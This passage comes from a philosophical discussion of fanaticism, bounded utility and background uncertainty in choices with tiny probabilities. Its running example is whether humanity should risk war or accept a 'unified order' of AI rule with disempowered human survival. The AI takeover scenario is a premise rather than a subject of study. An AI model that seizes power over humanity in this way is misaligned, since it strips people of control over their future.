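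He also replaces Negative Reflection with a more limited rule, the Sure Thing Principle. It says that if two options are equally good when some event doesn't happen, their ranking depends only on how they compare when it does. Together with Background Independence and a few other assumptions, this implies that people must be fanatical about gains or about losses, though not necessarily both. The exponential curve, for example, has a ceiling for good outcomes but falls without limit for bad ones. Because known background value can be bad as well as good, Background Independence forces the curve to keep bending downwards for bad outcomes. Someone who uses this curve refuses long shots at great goods but is fanatical about losses.

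This result does not by itself support choosing war, because a person who was fanatical only about losses could refuse war for a 10⁻³⁰ chance of human recovery, however valuable recovery would be.

A theory can avoid both kinds of fanaticism if a loss in one place can't always be made up for in another. Suppose value near us and value far away each have their own ceiling and floor, and the total is their sum. Russell shows that this theory satisfies Separability and Reflection. But on this theory, moving happy people from a region near its ceiling to an empty one would make the world better, even if nobody's life changed. Russell finds all the remaining positions strange and thinks it is too early to be confident in any of them.

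### Unlimited value and the largest possible future

A person can accept fanaticism and still refuse war, because the prize needed to justify war may be larger than any future the universe can hold. For example, three utility scales could each set extinction at 0 and disempowered survival at 1, with no upper limit. On the first, utility equals value. On the second, it is the square root of value. The third is logarithmic and rises by about 1 whenever the value of a large future doubles. All three lead to fanaticism, but the size of the prize needed differs greatly among them.

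| Scale | Value of recovery needed at 1 in 20 | At 1 in 10,000 | At 10⁻³⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to value | 6 | about 2,500 | about 2.5 × 10²⁹ |
| Square root | 36 | about 6 million | about 6 × 10⁵⁸ |
| Logarithm | 63 | about 10⁷⁵³ | a number with about 7.5 × 10²⁸ digits |

With recovery worth 10³⁵ units, someone whose utility equals value still chooses war in every version. Someone with the square-root scale chooses it at 1 in 20 and 1 in 10,000, and someone with the logarithmic scale chooses it only at 1 in 20. On the logarithmic scale, a future of 10⁵² lives has a utility of about 116, so a fanatic with this scale makes the same choice as a person with a ceiling of 116.

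Even on the first scale, a smaller estimate of the possible future makes war the worse choice when the chance of recovery is very small. Russell quotes Bostrom's figure that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could contain 10²³ biological humans. That is a million units, so war would be preferable only if the chance of recovery were above about 1 in 4 million.

A fanatic can object that the physical estimates might be wrong. In Wilkinson's case of research into positronium computing, blissful lives could continue for ever if the universe has a structure that it probably lacks. Anyone fanatical about gains has to take even that unlikely possibility into account. But AIs might build the same computers, and a unified order could be better placed to do so than the survivors of a war. If the minds in those computers count, the possibility of unknown physics may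 well be a reason to prefer the unified order.

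## Positions between fanaticism and its rejection

Some fanatics refuse the war because they think no possible future is good enough to justify it, and some people who reject fanaticism accept the war at ordinary odds. A person might also reasonably accept neither fanaticism nor anti-fanaticism. Tarsney argues for such a position, partly because fanaticism and the fullest form of anti-fanaticism each commit people to self-defeating preferences.

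### A game that is better than each of its prizes

Fanaticism implies that for every future, however good, there is a better one that a person would give it up for, even at long odds. Applying this repeatedly produces a version of the St Petersburg game whose prizes are futures instead of money. If the coin lands tails on the first toss, the prize is disempowered survival, worth 1 unit. Each further toss brings a future so good that its chance in the game, with extinction otherwise, is better than the previous prize for certain. For someone who follows expected value, these prizes are large enough:

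| Number of tosses | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Value of the prize | 1 | 8 | 128 | 4,096 |
| Chance multiplied by value | 0.5 | 2 | 16 | 256 |

A 1 in 4 chance of 8 units has an expected value of 2, so it is better than 1 unit for certain. A 1 in 8 chance of 128 units has an expected value of 16, so it is better than 8 units for certain, and the pattern continues forever. The game includes all these chances and never ends in extinction, so it is better than any one of them. By transitivity, the person would rather play than receive any particular prize for certain, although every game ends in one of those prizes.

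Caution doesn't remove the problem. Someone with the square-root scale needs prizes that grow faster, but fanaticism guarantees that such prizes exist.

A preference like this can lead people to make choices they know are worse than an alternative. Suppose there are three games. The small game pays the prizes in the table, the medium game's prizes start at 8, and the large game's start at 128. A fanatic can take the medium game or the large one. If they take the large game, they may look at their prize and then exchange it for a ticket to the small game, played with another coin. They know they would exchange it whatever it was, because they prefer the small game to any single prize. Taking the large game would therefore leave them with the small one, so they take the medium game. But taking the large game and keeping the prize would have been better however the coin landed.

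A fanatic could resolve in advance to keep the prize. Tarsney doubts that a past decision has the authority to override a preference the person still rationally holds. He thinks the fanatic's best reply is that, when a choice has infinitely many possible outcomes, even a rational person can't always avoid ending up with less than was available. He would be open to this reply if he found the arguments for fanaticism convincing, but he doesn't.

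This objection applies more to the general thesis than to the choice about AI conflict. The 14th prize in the game is worth more than 10³⁵ units, the value of recovery in the running example. If no future could be better than that, the game would have to stop there, and its last prize would be better than the game. Someone who prefers war at a 10⁻³⁰ chance of recovery is therefore open to the objection only if they would also accept ever smaller chances of ever larger prizes.

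### A circle of improvements

If fanatical preferences are irrational, it follows that rational people must be anti-fanatics only if we also assume completeness, which says that a rational person either prefers one of any two prospects or is indifferent between them. Without completeness, someone with no settled preference between war and the unified order could reject both fanaticism and anti-fanaticism.

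Anti-fanaticism also has a problem. Raising a 50% chance by 10⁻³⁰ seems as poor a reason for a sacrifice as creating a 10⁻³⁰ chance, so Tarsney states a general version of the thesis that covers both. On this version, there is some sure improvement and some small probability for which a rational person always prefers the improvement to moving that much probability from one outcome to another, however much better the second outcome is.

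He proves that this is incompatible with three principles that are very hard to deny. No Best Outcome is the principle that any outcome could be better, for instance if someone had one more happy day. Minimal Dominance is the principle that a rational person prefers a better outcome for certain to a worse one for certain. Acyclicity is the principle that a rational person's preferences don't run in a circle. The 10,000 trades that ruin a quantile discounter illustrate the conflict, and the proof covers every general anti-fanatic.

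A table with four equally likely cases shows how the proof works, if we pretend that a probability of 1 in 4 is too small to matter. The numbers in the table are levels, and each level is one improvement better than the one below it.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After one trade | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| After two trades | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| After three trades | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
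| After four trades | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose a baseline has level 0 in case 1 and level 5 in the other three cases. Improving every case by one level gives 1, 6, 6, 6, while raising only case 1 from 0 to 5 gives 5, 5, 5, 5. The anti-fanatic must prefer the sure improvement, so their first trade is 5, 5, 5, 5 for 1, 6, 6, 6. The later trades work the same way, and after four trades they are certain of level 4. By Minimal Dominance, this is worse than the level 5 they started with, so their preferences form a circle.

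Tarsney thinks Acyclicity is the easiest of the three principles for an anti-fanatic to give up, though giving it up is still a serious loss. Anyone whose preferences are complete and transitive has to refuse at least one of the trades. In refusing it, they prefer a small shift in probability to a sure improvement, even if they reject fanaticism about simple gambles.

People with bounded utility can let tiny probabilities decide their choices when they are near the ceiling, and the results can be more extreme than maximising expected value would give. Suppose, on the exponential scale with a ceiling of 100, that people have recovered and will have a future worth 25,000 units, apart from a one-in-a-googol risk of extinction. They can either remove the risk or add 1 unit of value (10¹⁷ good lives) to the world whatever happens. The extra lives add practically nothing to utility if humanity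 survives, because the future is already so close to the ceiling, and they add about 1 if humanity dies out, whereas preventing extinction would add about 100. A person with this utility scale therefore removes the risk, while someone maximising expected value would add the lives.

### Theories for committed anti-fanatics

Tarsney describes two theories that satisfy general anti-fanaticism or come very close. In one of them, compact expected utility, utility reaches a maximum instead of only approaching it. In his illustration, the limit is a trillion people living long, happy lives, and every better outcome has the same utility. No gamble can then be better than an improvement that lifts every outcome to the limit. If the 10¹⁷ lives in disempowered survival are happy, they are already past this limit, so recovery adds no utility and the unified order is better whatever the chance of recovery.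 If the limit were 100 units instead, war would be better at a 1 in 20 chance of recovery but not at 1 in 10,000. The theory violates Minimal Dominance, because a person whose limit is 100 units is indifferent between the certainty of 100 units and the certainty of 10³⁵. Tarsney finds this implausible, but he thinks that people who already accept that extra lives near a ceiling add almost nothing might be willing to say that they add nothing.

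The other theory is quantile discounting, the position-by-position comparison that rejects war at a 10⁻³⁰ chance of recovery but leads to circular preferences. At a 1 in 20 chance, war is better over too much of the line-up to ignore, so another principle is needed to settle the choice. Tarsney leaves open whether that principle should count the whole line-up or still discard some of it. The method also requires a ranking of all the outcomes, so a small free population and a large population under AI rule have no definite order in the line-up if they can't be compared.

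Other philosophers try to avoid fanaticism by rejecting a premise that supports it. Bottomley and Williamson (2025) observe that opponents can deny that a large enough prize always makes up for a small enough loss of probability. This blocks the series of trades that leads from a 1 in 20 chance of recovery to a 10⁻³⁰ chance, but it requires timidity at some step, which means refusing a slightly lower probability however much larger the prize. This position is reasonable only for someone who finds that refusal easier to accept than the gamble at the end of the series.

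Hong, whose work includes a "knowledge-first" approach to the St Petersburg game, takes seriously the idea of ignoring small probabilities. A simple rule based on knowledge is to ignore whatever you know won't happen. Someone who knew that people could never recover after a war would then choose the unified order, however valuable recovery would be, but someone who didn't know this would have to count the chance, even if they put it at 10⁻³⁰. Few people could claim to know that recovery is impossible, so the rule may exclude very little here.

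### What permissivism allows

Tarsney's view is a restricted form of permissivism. It allows bounded utility with a ceiling at any height, and lets people have no preference in some choices between a safe option and a long shot. It rules out both fanaticism in the strict sense and general anti-fanaticism.

On this view, someone who prefers war at a 10⁻³⁰ chance of recovery may be rational. Their utility might equal value up to 10⁴⁰ units and then level off. They would choose war in all three versions of the example, but would refuse it at a chance of 10⁻⁴⁵ however valuable recovery would be. Someone who refuses war at 10⁻³⁰ may also be rational, for instance because their utility levels off at 100 units. But it is irrational to have a policy of choosing war at any chance above zero whenever the prize is large enough, or a policy of never letting a tiny shift in probability outweigh a sure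 improvement.

A third person might have no preference between war and the unified order without being indifferent between them. Someone who was indifferent would consider the two equally good, so reducing the risk of extinction under the unified order from 25% to 24% would lead them to prefer it. The third person might still have no preference after that change.

A standard objection is that gaps like this can leave people worse off. Suppose the person turns down the unified order and can later choose between war and a harsher unified order with a 26% risk of extinction. If they have no preference between those two either, they might choose the harsher order, even though they could have had the milder one.

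Tarsney replies that preferences are intentions about future choices, and that rational people don't intend to take a course of action that is plainly worse than another available one. Someone who turns down the milder order must therefore intend to turn down the harsher one too, so their first choice has filled part of the gap in their preferences. If they keep to that intention, they will choose war.

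With the same device, a person can behave like an anti-fanatic through most of the cycle of trades. Tarsney imagines someone who begins with only one preference, for the starting row of the table over the last, and treats each trade as settling a preference. After three trades, they regard 3, 3, 3, 8 as at least as good as the starting row, and therefore better than the last, so they refuse the fourth trade. A person can also follow expected value in choice after choice, provided they don't intend to exchange every possible prize in the coin game.

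This is less restrictive for people who lean towards fanaticism. A rational person can rank any finite list of prospects exactly as expected value does, but cannot rank the table's five rows as general anti-fanaticism requires.

Tarsney acknowledges that his view gives up the common intuition that it is irrational to trade a very good future for a one-in-a-googol chance of a better one. He also acknowledges the worry that it offers too little guidance. That worry is especially serious for a choice that affects everyone, because two governments with the same evidence about AI systems could choose opposite futures without either being irrational. To criticise one of them, we would need a moral argument about how much danger it may impose on people for the sake of those who might live later.

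### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

Permissivism gives more guidance if we account for how little anyone knows about the value of the rest of the universe. Few decision theorists think it rational to choose a stochastically dominated prospect, one that is less likely than its rival to reach some level of value and no more likely to reach any other. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney shows that background uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about value that a choice doesn't affect, can make a risky option stochastically dominate a safe one.

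Suppose an action has a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of costing one. Considered alone, it doesn't dominate doing nothing, because it might make things worse. But it may dominate once we count all the value in the universe. For any target total, the action could make up the difference if the rest of the universe falls short by up to two lives, and could bring the total below the target if the rest exceeds it by less than one. The shortfall will usually be more likely than the excess. If this holds for every target, the action has a better chance than doing nothing of reaching each one, so it dominates.

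Dominance holds when the probabilities of neighbouring totals don't differ too much. In one of Tarsney's examples, an agent is 95% confident that the value elsewhere lies within 500 lives of zero. An action has a 50% chance of costing one life, a smaller chance of saving two, and otherwise no effect. Its expected value is positive if the chance of saving two lives is above 25%, and it is dominant if that chance is above about 25.2%. These thresholds are proportionally much further apart for a long shot. If the action might save 2,000 lives instead, it needs a chance above 0.025% to have positive expected value, but above about 0.3% to be dominant.

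The result depends on several conditions:

- Value must add up across the universe, and the value elsewhere must be independent of the choice and its results.
- The probabilities of extreme totals must not fall too fast. A double-exponential curve, on which neighbouring totals never differ in probability by more than a fixed factor, is good enough. A normal bell curve is not, because the factor keeps growing towards the extremes.
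- The spread of possible totals must be large compared with what is at stake.
- The rest of the universe might be bad on balance as well as good.

Tarsney argues that people who care about total value should meet the condition on extreme totals, because nobody has evidence that makes one enormous total far more probable than the next. Even a slight suspicion that the probabilities fall slowly as the totals grow is enough, because at the extremes the slowly falling probabilities make up nearly all of any average that includes them. No one knows an upper limit on the size of the universe either. He leaves open how to extend the result to an infinite universe.

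For any given spread, the long shot stops being dominant when its chance of success is small enough. If the alternative is saving one life for certain, the minimum chance for dominance is roughly 1 divided by the spread in lives. With a spread of a billion lives, which Tarsney considers cautious, the minimum is around one in a billion. Raising the prize to 10⁵² lives barely lowers it. At a chance of 10⁻³⁰, the long shot would not be dominant, and people could refuse it without violating the principle.

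### The three versions of the running example

A spread of a billion lives in the possible totals is far too small to affect the choice about war, because Tarsney's donor gives up one life, whereas war adds a 1 in 4 chance of losing 10¹⁷ lives. If the totals follow a double-exponential curve centred on zero and recovery is worth 10³⁵ units, we can calculate how wide the middle half of the totals must be for war to dominate the unified order.

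| Chance of recovery under conflict | Spread of value elsewhere that makes war dominant |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | about 8 × 10¹⁷ lives |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 3.5 × 10²⁰ lives |
| 10⁻³⁰ | about 3.5 × 10⁴⁶ lives |

Someone who thinks other civilisations are common could reasonably be uncertain by 10²⁰ lives or more about how many lives exist elsewhere. The observable universe contains at least 200 billion galaxies. If between one in a million and one in 100,000 of them had a civilisation of 10¹⁷ lives, there would be between 200,000 and 2 million such civilisations, a range of more than 10²³ lives.

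But the calculation assumes a smooth curve, and many people think life may well exist only on Earth. This puts a large share of the probability at a single point, where the rest of the universe contributes almost nothing. If it contributes nothing, the total reaches 1 unit only if humanity survives, and war makes that less likely. War can offset this loss only if the rest of the universe is bad on balance and a recovered humanity makes up for it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the rest is bad on balance. War is then dominant at a 1 in 20 chance of recovery only if the chance that we are alone is below 6%. For a 1 in 10,000 chance of recovery, the limit is about 1 in 8,000, and for a 10⁻³⁰ chance it is about 10⁻³⁰, and hardly anyone could be that sure that life exists elsewhere.

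Background uncertainty doesn't always favour war, because a dominant option must have the higher expected value. If recovery were worth only 10³⁰ lives and had a chance of 10⁻³⁰, background uncertainty with a spread of about 3 × 10²⁸ lives on the same kind of curve would make the unified order dominant.

The next table compares the theories when people count only the value at stake in the choice and, as before, the unified order gives no chance of recovery.

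| Theory | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻³⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | conflict | conflict | conflict |
| Bounded utility, ceiling of 100 | conflict | unified order | unified order |
| Compact utility, limit of a trillion happy lives | unified order | unified order | unified order |
| Quantile discounting at 1 in 2 quadrillion, otherwise expected value | conflict | conflict | unified order |

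When the chance of recovery is 1 in 20, the preference for war is fairly robust, since only a very low limit on utility reverses it. At 10⁻³⁰, the preference for the unified order is robust among theories that restrict the weight of tiny probabilities, and background uncertainty is unlikely to overturn it. At 1 in 10,000 the theories give different answers, and beliefs about the rest of the universe could matter. If someone's uncertainty about it were smooth and wide enough, war would stochastically dominate the unified order. They would then have to choose war even if their utility had a ceiling and a floor, because a bounded scale that always gives better outcomes more utility respects stochastic dominance.

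### Should distant galaxies matter?

It seems strange that a decision to risk war on Earth could depend on beliefs about alien civilisations, just as Wilkinson finds it absurd that beliefs about ancient Egypt could matter. Tarsney responds by imagining Methuselah, the only conscious being who will ever exist. Methuselah can choose between 100 years of happy life for certain and a 10% chance of 1,500 happy years, with a 90% chance of none. Either choice seems reasonable.

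Now suppose that a box will later add a random number of happy or unhappy years to the result. Half the time the number will be between −10,000 and 10,000. The safe option no longer guarantees 100 happy years, and the gamble gives a better chance of reaching 100 years or any other total. Tarsney thinks Methuselah should now gamble. For a utilitarian who cares only about the total, the same reasoning applies if the extra years belong to strangers in another galaxy.

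The comparison is convincing for someone who wants the universe as a whole to go well. Tarsney holds that people should ultimately care about how well things turn out, not about the difference they make. But many people who would choose between the two AI futures care mainly about what happens to humanity. To them, a flourishing civilisation in a distant galaxy doesn't make up for human extinction, so its value doesn't belong in the total. Without that value, the unified order gives a 75% chance of reaching at least 1 unit and war gives 50%, so war no longer dominates at any of the three chances of recovery.
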